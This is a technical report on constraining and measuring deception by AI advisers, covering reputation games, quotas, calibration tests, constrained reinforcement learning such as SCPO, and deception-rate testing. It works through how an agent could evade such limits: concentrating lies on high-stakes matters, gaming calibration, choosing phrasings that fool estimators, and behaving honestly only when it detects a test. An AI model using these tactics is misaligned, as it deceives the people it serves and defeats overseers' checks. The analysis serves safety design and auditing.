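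An expected budget penalizes lies using a multiplier that stays the same throughout, whereas under reputation the penalty for a lie is whatever the adviser could still earn from the client's trust. That amount is 20 at each of the first nine reports and zero at the tenth, so reputation offers no protection at the end of a relationship. The protection also disappears if the adviser can find a new client who hasn't heard of the lie.

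A client who starts with a probability of only 1/3 that the adviser is honest does much better. An opportunist who always waited for the tenth report to lie would gain nothing, because that report would be only 33% likely to be true and the client would ignore it. In one equilibrium, the opportunist tells the truth eight times and lies half the time on the ninth. The ninth report is then true with probability $1/3+2/3\times1/2$, or 2/3, so the client acts on it. If it proves true, the client's probability that the adviser is honest rises to 0.5. The client is then indifferent about trusting the tenth report, and does so 5% of the time. The opportunist therefore expects to gain 1 instead of 20, whether it lies on the ninth report, which gains 1, or waits for the tenth, which gains $0.05\times20$ on average.

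Salonen and Wiberg work through a five-period game with the same structure. A board chooses each period between a safe candidate, worth 0.5 a period, and an able one who is loyal with probability 1/3. The able candidate is worth 1 in a period of loyal behavior and 0 in a period of betrayal. If disloyal, the able candidate behaves loyally for three periods, betrays the board half the time in the fourth and always betrays it in the fifth. The board still appoints the able candidate in each of the first four periods, and is right to do so, because the wish to keep the job makes even a disloyal candidate behave loyally for most of the game. The board's average total is about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

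These equilibria rely on the observer learning the truth promptly. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), each sender plays twenty periods of a game modelled on Sobel's with the same receiver, who finds out after every period whether the sender lied. An investment adviser's client may wait years to find out, and may receive more reports in the meantime.

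### Observers who learn

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, an agent tries to hide its destination from an observer over 400 trips across a grid with five possible destinations. The observer is a neural network already trained on honest routes. It guesses the destination after seeing between 40% and 60% of each trip, then receives the full route and the true destination and updates itself.

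A fixed deceptive strategy from earlier work did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes, but became steadily less effective as the observer learned its patterns. An agent that adjusted its policy after each trip also declined, because it was always responding to an observer that had already improved. The paper's own method adjusts the policy's starting point every two trips to allow for the observer's next update. Throughout, it kept the observer's probability for the true destination lower than the other methods did, though its routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever destination the observer thought most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for the new method.

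A fixed deception limit can allow more lies as the observer learns to distrust the agent. Suppose a lie at first raises a client's belief error by 0.4, but the client learns to discount the adviser's reports, and later lies raise it by only 0.1. A cumulative budget of 0.4 would allow one early lie but four later ones. A per-step limit of 0.2 would rule out the first lie but permit the later ones. The client also discounts the adviser's true reports, and a cost that measures changes from the prior does not include this harm. A cost measured against a full-disclosure baseline would include it, because a trusted adviser could have brought the client's error close to zero.

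The agent can also exploit what the observer has learned. The client in the earlier example knows that reassuring reports about a fund are right two times in three. If the adviser starts calling every fund solvent, only half of its reassuring reports are right, but the client still believes each one with probability 0.67 until they notice the change. The signed error then averages 0.17 instead of zero. Average signed error is therefore a good warning sign, even though it is useless as a limit on a known policy. If it is clearly different from zero over many cases, clients have misjudged the adviser's policy, and the adviser may be deceiving them systematically.

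### A quota on reports

Economists have found one kind of cumulative constraint that encourages honesty. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) studies settings where people must report their preferences and would gain by exaggerating. In one example, two people choose between two options, and each may care a little (1) or a lot (2) about the outcome. For a single decision, everybody claims to care a lot. If they face many such decisions, the organizer can require each person to claim strong feelings in exactly half of them. People then do best to save their strong claims for the decisions they care a lot about, because a claim used on a minor decision is no longer available for a more important one.

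The general theorem covers any number of people and any finite set of preferences. The organizer requires each person's reports to match the known frequencies of the preferences, then decides each case as if the reports were true. As the number of decisions grows, reporting as truthfully as the quota permits becomes an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives people nearly the payoffs that full honesty would give. The organizer does not need payments or punishments. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later found that a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness was too tight, but the share of lies still shrinks to zero with the corrected bound.

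A quota fixes how many reports of each kind an agent must make, so anyone can check it by counting, without knowing which reports are true. A deception budget limits false beliefs, which somebody has to estimate. Suppose an adviser reviews ten funds, each sound with probability one half, and earns 1 for every fund it recommends. Without a quota, it recommends all ten. If it must recommend exactly five, every list of five earns the same, and even a small penalty for complaints is enough to make the truthful list the best one.

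The quota forces some false reports because the number of sound funds is rarely exactly five. With ten funds, an adviser who is as truthful as possible makes 1.2 false reports on average, or 12%. With a hundred funds the share is about 4%, and with a thousand it is about 1.3%. No adviser could reliably meet both this quota and a per-step limit that rules out false reports.

The theorem makes several other assumptions that an adviser may not satisfy:

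| Assumption | What happens to the ten funds without it |
|---|---|
| The organizer knows the true frequencies | If only 20% of funds are sound, a quota of five recommendations forces about three false reports |
| The cases are independent | If all ten funds stand or fall together, five of the ten reports are always false |
| The cases have similar stakes | If one unsound fund pays the adviser 20, it recommends that fund and rejects a sound one that pays 1 |
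| What one person knows does not affect what others want | If unsound funds pay 2 and sound ones pay 1, the adviser recommends the unsound funds first |

The last assumption is the most serious obstacle. Jackson and Sonnenschein study people who know their own preferences, but the client needs the adviser's knowledge of something that matters to the client. They also require the target to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average and nobody worse off. A truthful voter gains nothing by swapping two reports, because the target already favours the voter on the decisions they care about most, but an adviser whose commission is highest on the worst funds gains from every such swap.

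### Calibration

A calibration test is a more flexible cumulative limit. It checks whether an adviser's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the funds the adviser called 70% likely to survive, about 70% should survive. A client who takes a calibrated adviser's figures at face value ends up with the same beliefs as a Bayesian observer who has heard only those figures, and the client does not need to know the adviser's policy.

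An adviser can pass the test without being informative. The prosecutor could announce each of the judge's beliefs in the table, with or without a limit, and be perfectly calibrated every time. A prosecutor who announced a 30% chance of guilt for every defendant would also be perfectly calibrated.

Strict enforcement may help the speaker. In *Costly Miscalibration* (2021), Guo and Shmaya study a sender who is penalized for the gap between its forecasts and the truth. If the penalty is high enough, the sender can achieve the same payoff as if it could commit to a policy. The prosecutor would then win convictions in 60% of cases, compared with none when the judge has no reason to believe the reports. The penalty makes the reports credible, and the prosecutor uses that credibility to persuade. A designer who also wants to reduce the judge's residual error has to limit that error separately.

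An adviser can exploit a calibration test much as it can save up a deception budget for one large lie. Suppose the adviser with ten matters says it is "90% sure" of every report. Nine are true and the one about the major matter is a deliberate lie, so exactly 90% are right and the adviser passes. Understating its confidence on the routine matters offsets the lie that gains it 20. A per-step limit based on what the adviser knew would catch the lie, because the adviser is certain that the report is false and leaves a trusting client 90% sure that it is true.

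An auditor can close much of the loophole by testing major matters separately. Each client supplies only one, but the auditor can pool them across a thousand clients, and an adviser that says "90% sure" and is never right about them will fail almost at once. The total is used here to detect lies, not to permit some of them. This test still needs a lot of data. With 100 reports at 90%, chance alone typically moves the share of true reports by about 3 percentage points, so a small exaggeration could easily go undetected. The auditor must also eventually learn the truth about each matter and sort matters into categories that the adviser can't exploit. If the adviser can tell which major matters nobody will ever check, it can lie about those and be perfectly calibrated on the rest.

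## Training and testing agents under each kind of limit

The adviser in the constructed examples always finds the best policy that its limit allows. A real agent has to learn its policy from trial runs, and its designer can run only a finite number of tests to check whether it keeps to the limit. So an agent can break a well-chosen limit because training never enforced it, and the designer may not notice.

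### One multiplier or one for each state

The usual way to train under an expected budget is to learn the multiplier along with the policy. The survey by Zhao and colleagues writes the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big],$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. The algorithm runs a batch of conversations and adjusts the policy to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost of the batch was above $d$ and lowers it if the average was below.

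For the adviser with ten matters and a budget of 0.5, the multiplier ends up fluctuating around 20, where the best policy switches between always lying about the major matter and never lying about it. Training can swing between these two policies, which have costs of 1 and 0, and average 0.5 over time. But the designer deploys only one policy, and if training stops at the wrong moment, that policy always lies about the major matter. The designer could avoid this by saving both policies and choosing between them at random for each conversation. The swings are probably less abrupt in practice because neural networks change gradually, but meeting the budget on average during training doesn't guarantee much about the final policy.

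Other algorithms learn a separate multiplier for each state, which rises only where the agent violates the limit. If each report may be false with a probability of at most 5%, the multiplier would be 20 for the major matter and 1 for each routine one. Honesty on routine matters then does not reduce the penalty for the major lie. These algorithms have difficulty in states where no action satisfies the limit, because the multiplier there grows without bound.

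Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed penalty. Their policy minimizes

$$-Q(s,a)+\kappa\,\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,a)-\delta\},$$

where $Q$ and $Q_c$ are the expected future reward and cost of an action, $\delta$ is the limit and $\kappa$ is 5 in all their experiments. They prove that this gives the same solution as the multipliers if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest of them, and they admit that the largest is hard to estimate. On the adviser's scale, a $\kappa$ of 5 would be too small. It would deter the routine lies, which gain 1 each, but not the lie worth 20. A penalty that is too low fails first where the agent has the most to gain.

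### Filtering what the agent proposes

The second stage of Zhang and colleagues' method, after the penalty, is a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it. The filter relies on a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the future cost of an action. If the estimate is too high, the filter changes the action slightly in the direction that lowers the estimate, up to 20 times. This suits actions that can change by small amounts, such as a steering angle, better than sentences.

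Conservative Safety Critics, a 2020 method that Zhao and colleagues describe, carries over more easily. It discards any action whose estimated cost is above the limit and draws another from the policy until one passes. An agent could do the same with draft replies. But if the policy still earns more by lying, it will keep proposing lies, and repeated drawing gives each of them a new chance to slip through. Suppose that 90% of the adviser's drafts are lies, and that the critic stops 98% of lies and no true reports. The share of lies among the reports the client receives is

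$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1}\approx 0.15 .$$

If 99% of the drafts were lies, the share would be 66%. A filter therefore works best on an agent that has already learned to be mostly honest.

The critic also has to estimate the right measure of deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* includes a sample conversation in which a customer wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and long battery life, but the laptop being sold has none of these. Asked about the screen, the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and it is just as evasive about the weight and the battery. The judge marks none of the agent's statements as deceptive, yet by the end the customer believes that the laptop has all three features. A critic trained to detect false statements would miss this deception.

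### Tracking the highest cost so far

Multipliers and filters were both in use before Zhao and colleagues proposed State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), the algorithm that limits the expected highest cost in a run. Algorithms for reinforcement learning work with sums, so SCPO turns the maximum into one. Let $M_t$ be the highest cost before step $t$, and let

$$D_t=\max\{0,\ C_t-M_t\}$$

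be the amount by which the current cost exceeds it. With costs of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the increments are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. They add up to 0.5, the highest cost. SCPO then keeps the expected sum of the increments at or below the limit $w$.

SCPO changes the policy only slightly in each update, so that data from the old policy can still predict how the new one will behave. It also leaves a margin for errors in this prediction, and the margin grows with the length of the run. If SCPO solves each update exactly, the expected highest cost stays within $w$ after every update, but in practice it uses approximations. When no permitted update exists, it makes a recovery update aimed only at reducing the cost.

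Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach a goal. In some tasks the robots had to stay out of hazardous areas, and the cost was how far they intruded. In others they had to avoid pillars, and each step in contact with one had a cost of 1. Every constrained algorithm had a cost limit of zero. The researchers report full results for 14 combinations of robot and obstacles, each averaged over two training runs. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for four of them.

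| Method | Point robot, 8 hazards | Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | Swimmer, 1 hazard | Drone, 1 hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| One multiplier | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.077 |
| A multiplier for each state | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.054 |
| Constrained updates on the total cost | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.071 |
| Filter with a linear critic | 0.87 | 4.13 | 10.04 | 0.004 |
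| SCPO | 0.14 | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.042 |

SCPO had the lowest total cost in 12 of the 14 combinations and the lowest average cost per step in all 14. It usually earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained algorithm. For the point robot with eight hazards, both earned 2.58. SCPO lost the most reward with eight pillars, where it earned 2.42 and the unconstrained algorithm earned 2.61.

A filter that works in one setting evidently needs testing again in another. The linear filter was the best method for the drone with one hazard, but it made the swimmer's cost nearly nineteen times as high as with no constraint. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which is inaccurate when a robot moves in complicated ways. Zhang and colleagues' filter also did poorly for the point robot with eight hazards, with a cost of 0.59 against 0.54 with no constraint, although the survey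 reports that it reached zero violations on other benchmarks.

The experiments set the limit at zero, where an expected budget and a per-step limit forbid exactly the same behaviour. Every constrained algorithm was therefore searching for the same set of policies, and the comparison shows only which algorithm came closest. None reached zero in any of the 14 combinations. The experiments don't show how the policies would differ under a positive limit.

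In another experiment, total cost and cost per step did diverge. With a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest average cost per step but a higher total cost than several of its rivals. It took wider detours around the hazards, so its runs were longer and small costs had more time to add up. The same could happen to a careful adviser that explains every risk over forty messages. If each message has a small chance of confusing the client, its total cost may be higher than that of a brisk adviser that sends five.

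### Deception below an earlier peak

A step's cost adds to SCPO's sum only if it exceeds the highest earlier cost in the run. If an adviser's first lie raises a client's belief error by 0.6, and each of nine later lies, about other matters, raises it by 0.5, the first lie adds 0.6 to the sum and the other nine add nothing.

If the limit on the expected highest cost is 0.3, the adviser can tell all ten lies in half of its conversations, since $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. An expected budget of 0.3 would permit this in only about 6% of conversations, because the ten lies' costs add up to 5.1. A strict per-step limit of 0.3 would permit none of them.

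The peak can come from something other than a lie. If the client misreads an honest report and their error rises by 0.6, the adviser can then raise their error by up to 0.6 on every other matter without adding to the sum. If the cost is the level of error, a client who arrives with an error of 0.8 about one matter sets the peak at 0.8 before the adviser acts, so the limit gives the least protection to clients who are already confused.

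SCPO can track several costs, each with its own peak and limit. A designer could use a separate cost for each matter, so that a first lie about one matter would raise its peak even if the adviser had already lied about another. The adviser could still repeat a lie about the same matter without raising the peak, and the state would have to include ten peaks instead of one.

The running maximum also makes training harder. After the peak, the critic should predict zero future increments, so most of its training examples are zeros. Zhao and colleagues discard enough zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero examples. In a test with a drone and eight hazards, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. For deception, the discarded examples would come mainly from the part of the conversation after the worst deception so far, when the agent has the most freedom.

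### When each guarantee holds

Zhao and colleagues divide the methods in their survey into those that aim to be safe after training has converged and those that stay safe throughout training. The second group has stronger guarantees but needs stronger assumptions.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | Average total cost | After training, if it converges |
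| A multiplier for each state | Expected future cost from each state | After training, under strong assumptions |
| Filter with a learned critic | Estimated cost of each action | Only as far as the critic is right |
| SCPO | Expected highest cost in a run | After every exact update, but only on average over runs |
| Filter with a known model of the world | Cost of every step | During training too, if the model is right |

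The last row covers systems for which engineers have the equations of motion, or a simulator good enough to test an action before the robot takes it. For an adviser, the equivalent would be a model of how clients change their minds, such as the naive observer's update rule. A filter could use that rule to guarantee that no message raises a naive observer's error by more than 0.05, but the guarantee would not cover clients who update their beliefs differently.

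Other methods start from a policy known to be safe and widen it as they gather evidence. The survey describes one that lets the agent enter a state only if the state is safe even under the worst plausible prediction, is one step away from a safe state, and can be left again. An adviser trained this way might start with a set of approved disclosures and add a new phrasing only after tests show that clients understand it. Such training would be slow, and according to the survey, cautious exploration usually reduces reward.

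An agent needs to be safe during training if it learns from real customers, because every unsafe policy it tries misleads someone. If it trains on simulated customers, its early lies deceive nobody, and a guarantee that holds only after training may be enough. What it learns then depends on how those customers are simulated.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with SCPO can still exceed its limit in individual runs after deployment. They recommend adding an explicit safety monitor in critical applications.

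### Noisy estimates of belief

All these algorithms need a cost for each step, and calculating that cost for deception requires estimating what the client believes. Errors in these estimates affect cumulative and per-step limits differently.

Suppose an honest adviser sends 100 messages, none of which changes the client's belief error. The estimated change at each message has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when the estimates are added, so the standard deviation of the total is $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. If every estimation error were 0.05 in the same direction, the total would be off by 5.

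The largest of the 100 estimates is not protected in this way, because it is usually the one with the largest error. It averages about 0.125, although the true value is zero. With a per-step limit of 0.1, in 90% of conversations this honest adviser would appear to break the limit at least once. To cut false alarms to 5% of conversations, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.16. A real deception that raised the client's error by 0.1 would then set off the alarm only about one time in ten.

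An agent trained on these estimates would learn to send fewer messages. Under a limit of 0.1 on the expected highest estimate, an honest adviser could send only about 25 messages, because each message adds another chance of a large estimation error, even if it is no worse than the earlier ones.

A cumulative limit keeps its advantage only if decreases in the estimate can offset increases. Otherwise, the noise adds an average of 0.02 per message, or 2 over the conversation.

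Random noise in the estimates also helps a dishonest agent that can choose its words. Suppose it knows ten ways to phrase a lie, each of which would raise the client's error by 0.5, and the estimates of that increase have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent picks the phrasing with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.35, or about 0.25 if it has a hundred phrasings to choose from. The agent doesn't have to plan to fool the estimator, because training rewards whatever scores well.

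Taking the total or the maximum of an estimator's outputs does not correct a systematic error in them. If the estimator always fails to detect misleading omissions, adding up a thousand of its estimates won't reveal one. Engineers sometimes deliberately train a critic to overestimate cost, which is sensible for a robot moving near a wall. An AI adviser trained with such a critic would avoid saying useful things that a client might conceivably misunderstand.

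### Training a seller to mislead less

The training experiment in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* comes closest to testing these ideas on language models. Before training, the researchers measured how often eight existing models deceived a naive listener, played by another model that was not told to suspect deception. A third model, which the paper does not name, judged each utterance.

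In the four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls. The judge found deception in 36% of the seller's utterances, 12% of the nutritionist's, 17% of the charity worker's and 40% of the bargainer's. These rates average 26%, the paper's main rate for models not instructed to deceive.

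Telling models to be truthful did not reliably reduce belief misalignment. In the house task, where misalignment is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the instruction lowered gpt-4o-mini's score from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 0.49 to 0.65.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 9,700 pairs of house dialogues and tested it on another 2,400. They trained some versions to imitate dialogues and others by reinforcement learning with a penalty for belief misalignment at the end of each conversation. The best reinforcement learning version used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

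| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE, an older learning algorithm | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction that the paper reports. It describes the sacrifice in task performance as not significant, which seems too favorable, since the task reward fell by a quarter. Some of the lost reward may have come from misleading buyers, in which case losing it is not a drawback. Imitating filtered dialogues, presumably the less deceptive ones, roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so the simpler method may be better for some uses.

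The percentage is hard to interpret. Before rescaling, scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5, and a negative score means that the buyer ended up better informed. If the rescaling maps this range linearly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that leaves the buyer's error unchanged scores 0.67. In that case, buyers usually learned something from the ordinary model, which scored 0.49, and more from the trained model, which scored 0.11. Training would still have improved the model, but it would not have removed three quarters of all deception.

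The experiment penalized misalignment but did not constrain it to stay below 0.11 or any other number, so the agent could have learned to deceive more if the extra reward had outweighed the penalty. The penalty also applied to an endpoint measure, which ignores temporary false beliefs.

The trained model's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21, almost twice their mean of 0.11. If that is the standard deviation across individual conversations, and no score is below 0, then at least one conversation must have scored about 0.5 or more, because scores that were all close to the mean could not vary so much. A buyer in that conversation would have fared no better than the average buyer who dealt with the ordinary model. A designer with a per-run budget would have to count that conversation as a failure, regardless of the mean.

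The paper breaks its results down by task, model and prompt, but not by stakes. Without a breakdown by stakes, a seller that has stopped lying about backyards but still lies about whatever decides the sale could look much improved. The existing data would allow a start, because the buyers had every combination of preferences about the house's five features. The researchers could compare false beliefs about features a buyer wanted with false beliefs about features the buyer didn't care about. In the bargaining task, they could use the point value that each item has for each agent.

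### Average and per-prompt limits on language models

Some training methods for language models go beyond a penalty and set explicit limits, though on harmfulness rather than false belief. Wachi and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, as a representative way to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is, then uses a multiplier to keep average harmfulness below a limit. In this report's terms, that limit is an expected budget over prompts.

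Its harm scores can be negative for clearly harmless replies, so very safe replies to some prompts can offset harmful replies to others. For example, if nine replies score −1 and one scores +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. A model trained under this limit might become needlessly cautious about ordinary questions and still answer harmfully on the few where doing so earns the most reward.

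Rectified Policy Optimization, a later method, replaces the limit on the average with a limit on every prompt. It penalizes only the amount by which each reply exceeds the limit, so replies below the limit can't offset those above it. For the ten invented replies, the average excess is 0.8, whereas the ordinary average was −0.1, and only fixing the harmful reply reduces it. Counting only the excess in each training episode likewise turns the total violation into a hard violation.

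Replacing the harm score with an estimate of false belief would give an adviser something close to a per-step limit. A judge can often identify harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, from the text alone, but whether a reply deceives depends on the truth and on what the listener already believed. The same reply may inform one client and mislead another. Training also enforces a per-prompt limit only on the prompts it includes. If the prompts with the highest stakes are rare, the model may be trained on too few of them to learn to stay within the limit on such prompts.

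### What a clean test rules out

After training, the designer has to check how often the agent deceives. Suppose testers draw 3,000 turns independently and at random from the agent's ordinary use and find no deception. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so the testers can be 95% confident that the agent deceives in no more than about 0.1% of turns. In general, if $n$ sampled turns contain no deception, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$.

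Two agents can both deceive in 0.1% of turns on average, one by lying at random and the other by always lying in the most important 0.1% of turns. The second deceives everyone who asks it about something important.

A sample of 3,000 turns contains three of these important turns on average. It has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, so testers would probably catch the second agent lying. They might then report a deception rate of 0.1%, which is accurate but sounds reassuring. If they reported ordinary and important turns separately, the rates would be 0% and 100%.

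Even if testers find no deception in a random sample, they learn little about rare turns. If the sample contains three important turns and the agent is honest on all of them, the testers can be 95% confident only that it deceives on no more than 63% of such turns. To lower that bound to 1%, they would need to find the agent honest on about 300 important turns. A random sample would have to contain 300,000 turns to include that many, so looking for important turns and testing them separately takes far less work. Someone then has to decide which turns are important, just as someone had to set the weights for an expected budget.

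An expected budget is the easiest limit to test, because an average can be estimated from relatively few runs. For the adviser who lies about all ten matters in 5% of conversations, 3,000 conversations would give the average number of false beliefs to within about 0.08 of its true value of 0.5. A limit on how often a conversation may contain any lie needs a similar number of conversations. But no number of tests without a violation can prove that an agent keeps to a per-run budget or a strict per-step limit, since both must hold in every run. More such tests only lower the estimate of how often violations occur. An agent that deceives in 0.1% of its turns would still deceive a thousand times a day if it took a million turns a day.

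These calculations assume that samples are independent. Turns in the same conversation are not, because an agent that has lied once may be more likely to lie again, either to support the first lie or because the limit no longer binds. If the 3,000 turns come from 300 conversations of ten turns each, it is safer to use 300 as the sample size, which supports only the conclusion that at most about 1% of conversations contain a deception.

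A judge that detects 80% of deceptions and raises no false alarms weakens the bound only from 0.1% to 0.125%, provided it doesn't systematically miss the most serious ones. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest turns, it will flag about 30 of the 3,000, and that number typically varies by five or six by chance. A person would have to check every flagged turn to find three real deceptions among them.

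Finally, the sample has to resemble the agent's real use. If testers write their own questions, they may include none in which a lie would earn the agent much, and then even the agent that always lies on important turns would pass. An agent that can recognize a test could also behave honestly only during the test. Drawing turns from records of real conversations avoids both problems, but any deception the testers find will already have reached a client.
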